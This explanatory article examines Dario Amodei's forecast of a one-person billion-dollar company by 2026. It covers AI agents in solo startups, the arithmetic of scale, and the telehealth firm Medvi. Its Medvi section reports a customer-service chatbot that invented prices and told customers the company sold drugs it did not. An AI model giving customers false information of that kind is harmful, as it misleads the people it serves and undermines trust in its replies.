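# Dario Amodei's prediction of a one-person billion-dollar company by the end of 2026

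## What Amodei predicted in 2025 and said again in 2026

At an annual conference for software developers in May 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that the first billion-dollar company with one human employee would appear in 2026. He repeated the forecast at the same conference in May 2026 and said there was still time. The largest one-person company he mentioned then, which he did not name, stood at several hundred million dollars. As of 6 December 2026, there are 25 days left. Some commentators think such a company already exists. In April, the futurist Thomas Frey (2026) made that claim in *The One-Person Empire*, citing the telehealth business Medvi, though its founder runs it with his brother.

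The forecast rests on AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human supervision. A chatbot writes a sales letter on request, whereas an agent takes on the whole job. *The First Trillion-Dollar Company With No Employees* (Frey, 2026) describes sales agents that research prospects, build contact lists, write to each prospect and schedule the follow-ups, work that used to occupy a team of five. Anthropic's *Code w/ Claude SF 2026 recap* (2026) also includes a product in which a lead agent hands parts of a job to specialist subagents, each with its own instructions and tools. Anthropic sells these agents to the kind of founder the forecast is about, so Amodei has a commercial interest in people believing the forecast.

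### Altman's betting pool

Sam Altman, chief executive of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, had talked about a one-person billion-dollar company before Amodei did. *Could AI create a one-person unicorn?* (Paolo Confino, 2024), published in Fortune in February 2024, reported a conversation between Altman and Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian at a conference in September 2023. Altman told Ohanian that his "little group chat" of technology chief executives had a "betting pool" on the first year such a company would exist. He said it would have been unimaginable without AI and "now will happen".

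In the remarks that Confino quotes, Altman gives no year himself and does not say which years his friends picked, so the pool cannot be scored for accuracy. It is evidence that the heads of some technology companies took the idea seriously well before Amodei spoke. Amodei added a date and, by later accounts, a probability.

The "unicorn" in Confino's title is Silicon Valley's word for a private company valued at $1 billion or more. A valuation is what the whole company is worth, based on a sale, a funding round or a stock market. In a funding round, the price investors pay for part of the company implies a value for the whole: if they pay $100 million for a tenth of the shares, the company is worth $1 billion. Revenue is the money that customers pay over a year. The ratio of valuation to revenue, called the revenue multiple, varies a great deal from business to business. A software firm with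 $100 million of yearly revenue and a multiple of ten is worth $1 billion. A reseller with thin profits could take in $1 billion a year and, at a multiple of one half, be worth $500 million.

A company with a solo founder is also not necessarily a one-person company, because someone who starts a company without co-founders may still hire employees. In 2008, according to Confino, the dating website Plenty of Fish made $10 million in profit with its founder, Markus Frind, as its only employee. By the time the Match Group bought it for $575 million in 2015, about 75 people worked there, so it was no longer a one-person company.

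### The exchange of May 2025

Anthropic held its first developer conference, Code with Claude, in May 2025. Mike Krieger, then Anthropic's chief product officer, asked Amodei when there would be a billion-dollar company with one human employee. Amodei answered "2026".

Krieger replied that this was "not that crazy", since he had built a billion-dollar company with 13 people, according to Pragya Swastik (2025) in *Billion-dollar company with just 1 human employee coming in 2026*. He meant Instagram, which he co-founded and which Facebook bought for $1 billion in 2012; Confino gives the same headcount. The example partly supports the forecast, because it shows that a company with very few employees could sell for a billion dollars more than a decade before the present AI tools existed. But Instagram still had a team, and its example doesn't show whether a founder could have managed without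 one.

Accounts differ on who asked the question. SUCCESS's *The Neurological Edge* (2026), a magazine article on solo founders, says it was a reporter. daax-dev's *A Conversation with Dario Amodei & Daniela Amodei* (2026), a set of notes with quotations, and traeai's *A Conversation with Dario and Daniela Amodei*, a longer write-up on a Chinese site, both name Krieger. Both cover the 2026 talk in which Amodei looked back on the exchange. Krieger's reply about Instagram also fits their version. Amodei may also have discussed the forecast with journalists at the conference, and the magazine may have merged the two occasions.

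That would help to explain the odds, which a one-word answer would be unlikely to include. SUCCESS, traeai and Frey all report that Amodei put his confidence at 70 to 80 percent. All three were writing in 2026, about a year after the event, and none of them quotes him stating the figure. They may well have drawn on a single earlier report. The figure is probably right, since nobody offers a different one, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the year he gave.

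If the odds are right, Amodei left a 20 to 30 percent chance that no such company would appear in 2026. Someone who makes many forecasts at 75 percent confidence should expect one in four to be wrong. A miss here would therefore count against his judgment without refuting it, and a hit would not prove much about his calibration.

SUCCESS also quotes him as saying the company would be one "where you don't need a lot of human-institution-centric stuff to ...". Frey lists the most likely fields as proprietary trading, developer tools and automated customer service. A proprietary trading firm trades in financial markets with its own money, so it has no clients who want to meet someone. Developer tools are programs that programmers use in their work.

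Investors had given Confino a rather different list a year earlier. Alex Gurevich of Javelin Venture Partners expected the first one-person unicorn to sell either consumer software or goods directly to shoppers online. He thought software for large companies was less promising, because corporate buyers expect regular service and demand more security. Automated customer service is sold mostly to those buyers. Amodei and Gurevich both seem to assume that one person does best where customers don't require a human, but they seem to disagree about which customers those are.

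A one-person proprietary trading firm could reach the billion-dollar value in Amodei's forecast without anyone outside it finding out. A trader who works alone with his own capital needs no outside investors and has little reason to sell the firm, so nobody would set a valuation.

### The talk of 6 May 2026

A year later, Anthropic held the conference again in San Francisco. Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, spoke there for about half an hour on 6 May. Ami Vora, who had succeeded Krieger as chief product officer, moderated. Anthropic published the recording as *A conversation with Dario Amodei & Daniela Amodei* (2026). Its written recap of the event omits the forecast, so the accounts in circulation come from people who watched.

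Amodei recalled Krieger's question and his own answer, then described the progress so far. daax-dev appears to quote him most closely. He said, "There's been like two-person companies that are $1 billion built with AI," and said of one-person companies, "There's been like one person that's worth several hundred million." Seven months of 2026 remained, which he called "an eternity on the exponential". By "the exponential" he means the compounding growth of AI's abilities and use. traeai reports that the audience laughed.

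Summaries of this passage disagree about how much two-person companies are worth. The summary at the top of daax-dev's notes puts them in the hundreds of millions, but the transcribed quotation below it gives that figure for a single person and $1 billion for two-person companies. The writer seems to have run the two sentences together. traeai matches the quotation on both figures, and InfoQ's *Anthropic's Code with Claude Announces Managed Agents, Proactive Workflows, Capability Curve* (2026), the most careful press report of the day, agrees about the two-person companies. Amodei almost certainly said $1 billion for two-person companies.

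His meaning is less certain. InfoQ's reporter wrote that these companies had crossed a billion dollars "in valuation", but in the quotation Amodei says only that they "are $1 billion". In ordinary startup talk that would mean valuation, though it could also loosely cover revenue. Medvi, a two-person business, was well known in the spring of 2026, and Frey credits it with revenue of $401 million in its first full year and a pace of $1.8 billion for 2026. Amodei may have had Medvi in mind, but that is a guess. He named no company of either size, so nobody can check his claim.

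Amodei's solo example is also ambiguous, since "one person that's worth several hundred million" could describe a company with no staff or a solo founder whose company has some. He described a single case, though traeai's summary refers to several founders.

Taken at face value, the remark sets a demanding but not absurd target. If "several hundred million" means $300 million to $500 million, the company's value had to grow to between two and a little over three times its size in less than eight months to reach $1 billion. Such growth had become normal at Anthropic. InfoQ reports that Amodei had just told the same audience that Anthropic's revenue and usage grew in the first quarter at an annualized rate of 80-fold, against a plan for tenfold. An 80-fold annual rate means roughly tripling in one quarter. But Anthropic sells the models on which thousands of other businesses run, so its growth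 is poor evidence about how fast any one of its customers will grow.

Press accounts made the forecast sound firmer. The British weekly Eastern Eye wrote that Amodei "reportedly" said, "We're actually on track to achieve it". That quotation does not appear in daax-dev's notes, and it is stronger than the ones that do. A report that one person has got part of the way, with months left, is consistent with either being on track or falling short.

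Amodei also made broader claims in the same talk. He argued that a founder with an idea used to need years to gather the resources for it, and said he now saw an opening for "single individuals or very tiny teams", as CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on AI productivity* transcribes him. A tiny team's success would support that claim but would not fulfill the forecast, which requires a one-person company. Toward the end, Vora asked what excited him most about the next six months. He chose AI that multiplies people's work by "operating within an organization of humans", as traeai quotes him, over AI that does the work of many people for one person.

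The writer at traeai reads this answer as a partial retreat, with Amodei conceding that a small group with AI is more likely than a lone founder to do what once took hundreds of people. The quotation doesn't go that far. Vora had asked what the models would soon be able to do, and nothing in the quotation or in daax-dev's summary of the answer connects it to the bet. Amodei had restated the forecast for 2026 in the same conversation and, as far as the accounts show, had not changed its date or terms.

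### What his colleagues said

Some of the remarks reported alongside the forecast came from other people at Anthropic. According to Eastern Eye, Katelyn Lesse said individuals can now create agents for marketing, analytics and other functions that used to need large teams. It reports that Angela Jiang, who leads product for Anthropic's developer platform, said an "AI native" entrepreneur already has the technical means to build a billion-dollar company, but that success would still depend on whether the business idea caught on. The paper uses "reportedly" for both attributions, as it does for Amodei's. Its opening paragraphs also mention marketing and data analysis when describing Amodei's forecast, so a hurried reader could easily credit him with all of these remarks.

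Jiang's claim and Amodei's need different evidence. Jiang's is about what the tools can do, and it could be true for years without anyone building the company. Amodei predicted that someone would build it by the end of 2026, which requires both good enough tools and a founder who picks the right product, finds enough customers and keeps working alone.

### Why the wording matters

Retellings of the forecast use phrases that don't mean the same thing. Krieger asked about one human employee. SUCCESS describes a company "run by a single person", and InfoQ refers to a "one-person billion-dollar company". Confino, describing Altman's version, writes about a founder who reaches a billion-dollar valuation without hiring anyone.

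If an owner who is not on the payroll works with one person who is, the company has one employee and arguably meets the literal terms of Krieger's question. But it is plainly not a one-person company, and it would not qualify under Altman's version because the founder hired someone. Medvi, with its two brothers, is close to this case. "Run by one person" is looser still, because one person can run a company in which dozens work.

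Contractors open a wider gap between a company's headcount and the number of people doing its work. A founder could pay them for design, programming and customer support and still report a headcount of one. Dan Sutera, a startup founder whom Confino interviewed, would "put an asterisk" next to a record reached this way and reserve full credit for a founder who did it without contractors. Altman and Amodei do not say in their surviving remarks whether contractors count.

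It is also unclear what counts as a billion-dollar company. Frey called Medvi a unicorn because of its sales, but the term refers to valuation, and a company with $401 million in revenue can be worth far more or far less than $1 billion. A company that never raises money may have no outside valuation until it is sold. SUCCESS reports that Base44, an AI tool for building apps, had no outside funding. Its price became public when the website company Wix bought it for $80 million in cash. Its founder, Maor Shlomo, had no co-founder, but by then he had a team of eight.

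## The case that one founder with AI agents can do it

Founders hire because the work soon becomes more than they can do alone, and much of it requires skills they lack. Hiring takes money, which a company with no sales yet usually has to raise from investors. Amodei described this burden in May 2026 when he spoke of resources that founders had to "accumulate over several years", according to a CEOInterviews transcript. If AI agents do the work for a usage fee, the founder can skip most of the hiring and much of the fundraising.

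Amodei also described how the models' share of the work had grown. They began by helping to write code, then moved on to software engineering as a whole, which includes planning, testing and maintaining programs. In the latest stage, as traeai quotes him, models help people think about "entire business units, entire economic units, as a task". This stage matters most to the forecast because writing code is a small part of running most companies. But Amodei claimed only that models help people think about a business unit, such as a sales department, and that falls well short of running one.

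His colleagues Lesse and Jiang went further. They lead the team that builds Anthropic's developer platform, according to Sequoia Capital's *Anthropic's Katelyn Lesse & Angela Jiang*. According to Eastern Eye, Lesse described marketing and analytics agents that do the work of those departments instead of helping someone think about it. If Jiang is right that the necessary technology already exists, and no billion-dollar solo company appears by 31 December, the reason will be that nobody's idea caught on. That is hard to test from outside, because a company stays small whether it lacks customers or adequate tools.

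Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba.com President*, makes a similar argument about trade in goods. Kuo Zhang, who runs the online wholesale marketplace Alibaba.com, writes that founders used to give up control to investors to pay for staff who handled customs, procurement and compliance. He expects a buyer's agent and a seller's agent to negotiate directly and finish in minutes what now takes weeks. The founder would still supply direction and quality control.

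Some companies already work partly this way. The Irish Times' *No employees and prototypes within days* (2026) describes two entrepreneurs from Helsinki, Claudio Reiter and Leon Busch, who built two automated biotech laboratories and then assigned an agent to build a third. The agent manages a budget of roughly $500,000, buys instruments and instructs the contractors. Helena Gagern, who runs a venture fund in San Francisco, recalls in the same article a founder with a drug in animal testing and no employees. She also says she has seen companies make tens of millions in their first year without venture capital. Gagern names none of these companies, and a drug in animal testing is years from revenue. Still, her examples fit Amodei's claim that founders need to gather fewer resources before they start.

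### What agents do in a one-person software company

The argument is easiest to make for software, because computers can test much of the product automatically and an extra copy costs almost nothing to deliver. The founder still has to prepare the business for the agents. *The One-Person Multimillion-Dollar Company Is No Longer a Theory*, an advocate's essay from November 2026, advises founders to set up ordinary business systems first, such as a customer database, an accounting package and a support desk, and then to teach the agents what each system does, which decisions need approval and which actions are off limits.

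Product work starts with finding out what users want. Nolan (2026) reports in *Solo founders are using AI to do the work of entire teams* that Maor Shlomo, the founder of the app-building tool Base44, made an agent that sifted user feedback for product ideas. Once a founder picks an idea, a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code reads the existing program, writes the change, runs it and fixes any errors. The founder then tries the result and asks for changes. Structured AI, a New York company that checks building designs, recorded a conversation with potential customers, loaded it into Claude Code and asked for a prototype, which took two days, according to Inc. Russia.

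In *The one-person unicorn*, Christopher Horne (2026) writes that he had tried on and off for two years to make a skipping-rope game feel right on a phone. In September 2026 he described the game to Claude Fable 5.1, which got the central mechanic right on the first attempt, and he finished it in two days. The store listings, screenshots, release tools and advertising took the rest of the week. The post promotes his next company and gives no sales figures for the game.

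Claire Vo, founder of ChatPRD, an AI tool for product managers, argued in 2024 that a solo builder is faster because work doesn't have to pass between product, design and engineering staff. Every's *She Built an AI Product Manager Bringing in Six Figures* quotes her as saying this improves quality as well as speed.

Shlomo had one agent crawl his platform and flag screens that might confuse users, while others wrote and ran quality tests. Nolan notes that companies would normally split this work among a product manager, a test engineer and a developer. Engineers at the finance company Ramp, interviewed in Anthropic's *Q&A*, also use adversarial review, in which one agent looks for faults in another's code. The founder decides when the product is good enough to release, a judgment that is harder to automate than the tests. Amodei said in May that models improve fastest where a test gives a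 clear pass or fail, and that security flaws and poor design are harder to check.

An AI support agent needs access to the help pages, the customer's account and the payment system. It reads a message, looks up the account, compares the request with the founder's rules, then replies, issues a refund or passes the case to the founder. Ben Broca, who runs an AI company alone, has AI tools that answer customers, sign up subscribers and grant refunds, according to Hindustan Times' *The Rise of Million-Dollar Companies With Just One Employee*, a Wall Street Journal report from July 2026. Shlomo also tried a support bot but shut it down after two weeks because he found he needed to read the tickets himself to know what was happening in his product, not because the bot failed.

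AI agents can do some of a company's marketing. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude for Small Business* describes a package, launched in spring 2026, that links its Claude models to common business software. To run a campaign, Claude finds a slow stretch in the company's revenue, checks how earlier campaigns performed in the customer database HubSpot, drafts a promotion and makes the images in the design program Canva. The owner approves the campaign before anything goes out. Shlomo used a program that turned changes to his code into daily posts about new features. He says it took a while before the posts sounded like him.

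AI can save a lot of time and money on single tasks. Anthropic (2026) reports that one of its marketers, who had never written code, used Claude Code to cut the time to make an ad from 30 minutes to 30 seconds. Alex Willen, who runs about 12 online retail brands without staff, used to pay $2,000 to $5,000 for a product photo shoot, according to Under30CEO's *Solo Business Applications Climb as AI Fills the First Hire*. After he rebuilt one brand's neglected web shop with AI help and ran AI-assisted ads, the shop's share of the brand's sales rose from about 1 percent to roughly 30 percent in a recent month. But someone still has to check the work. Asplund, in *Head of Product Marketing at SaaS startup on automating product marketing*, interviewed a woman who runs a startup's product marketing alone with agents and reviews everything before it reaches customers or the company's leaders.

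In sales, an agent can sort incoming inquiries by how promising they look, answer the routine ones and book meetings for the rest. According to Kieran, in *I've built this constellation of nine agents*, Vo has one agent, Sam, that answers every sales inquiry and another, Polly, that manages her calendar and briefs her before meetings. Dana Snyder, a consultant to nonprofits whom Nolan also interviewed, gives an agent a list of conference speakers and a message to send them on LinkedIn. The founder chooses whom to approach, sets the prices and takes the important meetings.

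Bookkeeping suits agents because most of it is matching records. At the end of the month, Claude compares the books in the accounting program QuickBooks with the payments received, flags whatever doesn't match, writes a plain-English profit-and-loss statement and assembles a file for the accountant. The founder settles the flagged items. TechInformed's *anthropic brings claude workflows to small businesses* points out that a human accountant still reviews the result. For a solo founder, that accountant is a contractor, so even Anthropic's own workflow relies on outside help that some people would not allow in a one-person company.

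The evidence is thinnest for legal work. Anthropic's package includes a contract reviewer and a link to Docusign, which sends contracts for signature, tracks them and files the signed copies. The founder decides whether to accept the terms and when to pay a lawyer. Neither Shlomo nor Snyder mentions handing legal work to an agent, and Nolan reports that industries with complex compliance rules need human oversight at more points than a lone founder can easily manage.

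### How one agent hands work to others

A single agent could in principle do all these jobs, but it can only work from a limited amount of text at a time, called its context. This includes its instructions, the files it has opened and a record of its work so far. If one agent handles refunds, code and advertising, its context fills with material irrelevant to its current task, and its work gets worse. Transcripts Wiki's *Claire Vo* lists this overload as the main reason Vo gives each agent a separate role.

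Suppose a founder wants to offer customers a yearly subscription. The founder tells a lead agent, which divides the job. One subagent writes a specification, another changes the billing code, a third tests it and a fourth rewrites the pricing page. Each receives a short brief and only the files and tools it needs. It works in its own context and returns a result. The lead agent compares the results with the original request, sends back faulty work and shows the founder the finished change. According to daax-dev, Amodei expects more layers, in which subagents hand out parts of their own tasks.

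The newsletter item *he built a 3-person team for $15* (Claude Code for Non-Coders, Marketers & Business Owners, 2026) describes a small version of this setup, run by a founder called George. A product agent writes the requirements, a design agent specifies the screens, and an engineering agent builds and tests the feature. A feature that used to take him six to eight hours now takes two to three and costs $15 to $40. He has shipped more than 40 features this way. He still reviews everything, which takes about a fifth of the effort of his old job.

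That remaining fifth limits how much he can produce. In his talk, Amodei referred to Amdahl's law, a formula from computing for how much faster a process gets when only part of it speeds up. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. For George, *p* is about 0.8. Even if his agents worked instantly and for free, he could produce at most five times as much as before, because he would spend all his time reviewing. To do the work of 100 people, a founder would have to cut his own share of the work to 1 percent.

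So a founder who approves everything cannot build a company close to the billion-dollar size in the forecast. Anthropic's small-business package lets owners approve a plan first or, once they are ready, let a task run from start to finish. A one-person billion-dollar company would depend on the second setting. Researchers have tested whether agents are reliable enough for this by giving them businesses to run. Rezazadeh and Bonehgazy (2025) write in *Digital Co-Founders* that agents also create work for a solo founder, including writing instructions and overseeing the systems. In October 2026, Fortune reported that Anthropic calls human attention the bottleneck when one person runs many agents.

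Vo's company also shows why claims about headcount need checking. Kieran calls her "the only human" at ChatPRD, which has nine agents and more than 100,000 users. International Business Times' *The Next Million-Dollar Company Could Have Just One Employee* (2026) says, more narrowly, that she is the only full-time human employee. The Wall Street Journal report says she hired an engineer after nine months. Mind the Product's *Product Minds*, an earlier interview, describes a team of five, including two engineers who worked Monday to Friday. Her agents may do most of the routine work now, but other people helped build the product.

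### What $1 billion requires

A company valued at 10 times its annual revenue needs $100 million a year in revenue to be worth $1 billion. At $50 a month, each customer brings in $600 a year, so the company needs about 167,000 customers. If 5 percent of them write to support in a given month, the company gets about 8,300 requests. The multiple, the price and the 5 percent are illustrative assumptions.

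| Revenue multiple | Yearly revenue needed | Customers at $50 a month | Support requests a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $200 million | about 333,000 | about 16,700 |
| 10 | $100 million | about 167,000 | about 8,300 |
| 20 | $50 million | about 83,000 | about 4,200 |

Investors pay a higher multiple of revenue when they expect it to grow quickly, so a young company that doubles its revenue every few months needs far less of it to be worth a billion dollars than a company with steady revenue does.

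At ten minutes each, 8,300 requests would take about 1,400 hours a month, or the full-time work of eight or nine people. If an agent settled 95 percent of them alone, the founder could answer the remaining 415 or so in about 70 hours. But if the founder spent even one minute looking over every reply before it went out, that would take nearly 140 hours, close to a full-time job. One person can handle support for a company of this size only if the agent can answer most customers unsupervised.

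Broca's business is a useful check on these figures. The company, named as Polsia in CzechCrunch's *Nová éra podnikání*, sells agents that run the operations of small firms. He launched it in December 2025, and by July it had 10,000 paying customers and was on track for $10 million in revenue for the year. That is about $1,000 per customer a year, or $83 a month. At the same price, he would need 100,000 customers to reach $100 million, ten times as many as he had. His AI tools might well handle the extra requests, but some critics think finding the extra customers would be harder.

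Broca avoided building a team but still needed capital, which complicates the claim that AI removes the need to gather resources. He says he has saved millions in salaries by not hiring software engineers, yet he has raised $30 million from investors. He needed the capital partly because each new customer adds to an AI company's computing bill. He lost money on many customers' accounts while he paid Anthropic, which charges by usage, to run their requests. He has since switched to free open-source models from China.

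AI costs are easier to afford for a company that uses AI mainly to run its own operations. Nolan reports that lean startups can pay hundreds of thousands of dollars a month for AI, especially if their agents run all the time. J.P. Eggers, a professor of entrepreneurship at New York University, told her that this spending can rival the salaries it replaces. At $500,000 a month, AI would cost $6 million a year, which is six times the revenue of a company that brings in $1 million but only 6 percent of the revenue of one that brings in $100 million. Nolan adds that a founder can adjust computing costs more easily than a payroll, and that agents, unlike early employees, don't expect shares.

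The fields that Frey says Amodei named all bring in a lot of money per worker. In proprietary trading, a strategy that earns 20 percent a year on $5 million would earn $100 million a year on $500 million for about the same work, if the market is deep enough to absorb the larger trades. But a buyer might pay only a low multiple of those profits because they depend on one trader.

Developer tools sell to programmers, who can often install a product, read its documentation and solve problems without help. One program serves every user, so revenue can grow much faster than the work. Automated customer service software brings in more from each buyer than developer tools do. At $10,000 a month, 834 corporate customers would be enough for $100 million a year. The software does work that customers would otherwise pay a call center to do, so the seller doesn't need its own call center. But Nolan lists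 sales to large companies among the things that are hard to do alone, and many people at those 834 companies would expect the founder to return their calls.

### What the founders say, and what they sell

The founders in Nolan's article, published in Fortune in May 2026, describe what AI could and couldn't do for them. Shlomo had spent seven years building a data company with investors' money and more than 100 staff, and he wanted to see what he could build without them. He made Base44 in four months. Within a month of its launch in February 2025 it had brought in nearly $1.5 million, and in June he sold it to Wix.

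He also says that, with nobody else to watch the servers, he set an alarm for every two or three hours at night. One night this let him catch a crash within ten minutes instead of six hours. Monitoring software or an agent could take over that chore. His reason for selling is a more serious problem for the solo case. He thought a global product needed consumer marketing skills that he didn't have and Wix did. "I'm a product person," he told Nolan, and said he needed help to make the company big. He had reached that view by the time he sold for $80 million, which is 8 percent of $1 billion.

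Snyder, who had no technical background, spent six months using Replit's AI coding tools to build a platform that guides nonprofits through setting up a monthly giving program. She aims it at the roughly 93 percent of American nonprofits that are too small to afford a consultant. One of its agents, loaded with her methods, suggests three names for a program based on a charity's answers to a set of questions. Coming up with names used to take a consultant hours. She manages most of her clients through the platform and remains its only full-time employee. Her business is good evidence that AI can replace a missing programmer, but Nolan doesn't give its revenue, so it offers little evidence of how large such a business can grow.

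Eggers sees the solo company as the end of a long trend. He says one-year-old companies had seven to nine employees fifteen or twenty years ago, and three or four a couple of years ago. Cloud computing and outside contractors explain part of that decline, and AI now fills some of the roles that contractors took. The trend need not continue down to one person, though, because the last employee may be the hardest to replace.

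Anthropic and other advocates have something to sell to solo founders. Anthropic also provides free Claude credits to a program for 15 aspiring solo entrepreneurs. Zhang's article recommends Accio Work, a tool for people who run a business alone. Broca's customers are entrepreneurs who want AI to run their firms, and Shlomo's Base44 sells to people who want to build software without programmers. These advocates know the tools well, and several have built real businesses with them, but each gains if more people believe that one person is enough to build a company.

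Snyder and Eggers, who have less to gain, make more modest claims. Snyder, who sells to charities, says AI frees her from repetitive tasks so she can think. Eggers ran an experiment with Microsoft in which business students used agents to try to build startups. He found the agents good at individual tasks and at brainstorming, but the students had to take much of the output "on faith" because nobody in the room had the specialist knowledge to judge it.

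## The case that it has already happened: the telehealth company Medvi

The claim that the one-person billion-dollar company already exists rests mainly on a New York Times profile of Matthew Gallagher and his company, Medvi, published on 2 April 2026 and reprinted in The Star as *How AI helped 1 man (and his brother) build a US$1.8 billion company* (2026). Gallagher, who had previously sold wristwatches by subscription, started Medvi to sell weight-loss drugs and paid other companies for the medical expertise he lacked. He set the company up in two months with more than a dozen AI tools and $20,000, which covered the software and the first month of marketing. Medvi opened in September 2024, took in $401 million in 2025 and was on track for $1.8 billion in 2026. Its only full-time workers were Gallagher and his younger brother, Elliot.

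Altman told the Times by email that he appeared to have won the bet with his friends about when such a company would appear, though the profile doesn't give the year he had picked. He added that he "would like to meet the guy." But the Times itself wrote that Medvi is "technically not" a one-person billion-dollar company, because Gallagher had hired his brother and used contractors. Altman also has an interest in the story, since OpenAI's ChatGPT was one of the tools Gallagher used.

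Medvi's sales figures are better supported than most claims about tiny companies. Medvi let the Times examine its financial records to verify its revenue and profit, and the Times also interviewed Gallagher's business partners. *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi* (Buntz, 2026), an article in the trade publication Drug Discovery & Development, mentions a search-marketing specialist who thought Medvi's web traffic was far too low for its reported sales, and an accountant who recommended an audit. Outside estimates of web traffic are rough, and a reporter who has seen the books can judge the sales better, although the Times's review was not an audit.

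### How the business works

Medvi is closer to an advertising business than to the online clinic its customers see. It sells access to other companies' doctors and pharmacies. Its main products are GLP-1 drugs, which imitate a gut hormone and reduce appetite. A customer sees an ad and pays on Medvi's website, where the first month's supply cost as little as $179 when the company opened. Software from one of two partners, CareValidate or OpenLoop Health, then connects the customer with a doctor. If the doctor writes a prescription, a pharmacy fills it and ships the drug. Pharma Now's *Medvi's GLP-1 Model Exposes Compounding Enforcement Gaps* (2026) reports that Medvi relies on asynchronous prescribing, in which the doctor reviews a patient's information without a live appointment.

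The drugs are cheap because they are compounded, which means a pharmacy mixes them itself instead of supplying the manufacturer's brand. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not check compounded drugs for safety or effectiveness before they go on sale. Federal law generally bars pharmacies from copying approved drugs, except during shortages. Buntz notes that the FDA declared an end to the shortage of tirzepatide, the ingredient in Zepbound, in December 2024 and of semaglutide, the ingredient in Wegovy, in February 2025.

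Medvi must therefore have taken in most of its $401 million after both shortages ended. Many sellers stayed in the market by adding an ingredient such as vitamin B12 and calling the result a personalized drug. On 1 April 2026, the day before the profile appeared, the FDA said such a mixture may still count as a copy unless the prescriber documents a significant difference for the individual patient. Under a strict reading of that rule, Medvi could have to stop selling much of what it now offers.

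### Which work AI did, and which it didn't

Gallagher used ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to build the website, and AI wrote much of the company's code and advertising copy. Midjourney and Runway generated images and video. He also made AI agents that passed information between his software systems, and other AI tools that analyzed the business's performance.

Customer service went less smoothly. Gallagher tested the chatbot by asking it for lasagna recipes, and needed several tries to stop it from giving them. After the launch it sometimes invented prices, which he honored, and it told customers that Medvi sold hair-loss drugs when the company did not. When customers asked for a person, it transferred them to his cellphone, and he took more than 1,000 calls. He then connected Medvi to call-handling programs run by OpenLoop and CareValidate.

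| Work | What AI did | What other people and firms did |
|---|---|---|
| Software and website | Wrote code and text, linked systems | Two contract engineers, added later |
| Advertising | Made images, video and copy | Media agencies bought ads; affiliates brought in customers |
| Customer service | Answered routine questions | Gallagher took calls, then OpenLoop and CareValidate |
| Prescribing, pharmacy, shipping, compliance | No reported role | CareValidate, OpenLoop and their doctors and pharmacies |
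| Accounts | Early bookkeeping | An accounting firm |
| Legal work | No reported role | An online legal service, then a law firm |

Buntz adds account managers to the list of outside help. Affiliates are independent marketers who earn a commission for each customer they send.

As Medvi grew, Gallagher moved work from AI to people. He replaced AI accounting tools with an accounting firm, hired engineers on contract and handed off the phone calls. This is some evidence against the argument that agents will take over whole departments. Gallagher used AI to start Medvi and keep its costs down, but he paid professionals at several points where mistakes became expensive.

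The profile compares Medvi with Hims & Hers, a publicly traded rival that had 2,442 employees and revenue of about $2.4 billion in 2025. That is just under $1 million per employee, against about $200 million for each of Medvi's two workers. The comparison flatters Medvi because most of the people who serve its customers work elsewhere. If doctors spent only ten minutes a year on each of Medvi's 250,000 customers, they would need almost 42,000 hours, roughly the full-time work of 21 doctors. Pharmacists, packers and call handlers would come on top of that. (The ten minutes is an illustrative guess.)

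Profit is a fairer comparison because it is what remains after a company pays its outside firms as well as its staff. Medvi kept 16.2 percent of its 2025 revenue, or $65 million, while Hims & Hers kept 5.5 percent, or about $132 million. Medvi spent the other $336 million mainly on the telehealth platforms and marketing, followed by software. Medvi also did better than Gallagher's earlier watch company, Watch Gang, which had 60 employees and never made a profit. AI probably made Medvi unusually lean, but spending little on compliance and honest advertising could also raise a company's margin.

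### The FDA's warning letter

The FDA sent warning letters to 30 telehealth companies on 20 February 2026 and published them on 3 March, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA ramps up crackdown on GLP-1 drug compounding*. In its announcement, the FDA described two main violations: implying that compounded drugs were the same as approved ones, and putting a company's own name on products as if it had made them. The announcement doesn't name the companies, but Moon, Alkire and Close include Medvi in their list of recipients.

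Buntz reports that the FDA's letter to Medvi objected to phrases such as "Same active ingredient as Wegovy® and Ozempic®", which in the agency's view falsely suggested that it had approved or evaluated the compounded product. The FDA also objected that the site presented Medvi as the compounder of its drugs. If Medvi failed to fix the violations, the agency could seize products or seek an injunction.

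In a warning letter, the FDA states what it believes a company has done wrong. The letter carries no fine, and no court has ruled on the claims in this one. The FDA had sent thousands of letters about misleading drug advertising in the previous six months, so it had not singled Medvi out.

In a statement on 8 April, Medvi said the letter concerned someone else. In *AI-Powered Drug Marketer Medvi Responds After Allegations About Fake Doctors and Patients*, an article for the technology site Futurism, Harrison Dupré quotes Gallagher as saying that his company "has never received a letter from the FDA". Gallagher said the FDA had looked at a .io site with outdated text, run by an affiliate marketing agency, and that Medvi's real site has a .org address. He said that Medvi made the affiliate remove the material and that he understood the affiliate had itself replied to the FDA.

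Medvi's reply doesn't fit the record very well, though the company may well have had such an arrangement with the affiliate. The FDA addressed the letter to "MEDVi, LLC dba MEDVi" and used a Medvi email address. When Futurism first looked at the .io site in 2025, the site had no notice that an affiliate ran it, and it directed questions to Medvi's help desk. Harrison Dupré also found that Medvi's main site showed the same Medvi-branded bottles in December 2025, the month of the violations cited in the letter. The company appears to have removed them after the letter. She asked who the affiliate was and when it had taken over the site, but Medvi did not answer.

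### Invented doctors and altered photographs

Futurism investigated Medvi in May 2025, almost a year before the profile. Harrison Dupré's article, *This Sleazy GLP-1 Prescription Site Is Using Deepfaked "Before-and-After" Photos*, reported that the company was using photos of strangers as pictures of its patients. One supposed patient, "Michael P", was a Reddit user who had lost weight in the mid-2010s after he gave up alcohol. Someone had changed his face in the photos, apparently with AI. Tzvi Doron, an osteopathic practitioner whom Medvi listed among its doctors, said he had nothing to do with the company and asked it to remove him.

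Gallagher acknowledged part of this to the Times, saying that Medvi's first site used weight-loss photos from around the web with the faces changed. According to the profile, he later replaced them with pictures of real customers. Harrison Dupré disputes that in *Why Is the New York Times Laundering the Reputation of a Sleazy AI Startup*. She found an archived version of the main site from March 2026 that showed "patients" with the same names as before but different bodies and faces. In the new picture of one of them, Sandra, her fingers melted into her phone, a common flaw in AI-generated images. Medvi did not respond to Harrison Dupré's questions about the pictures.

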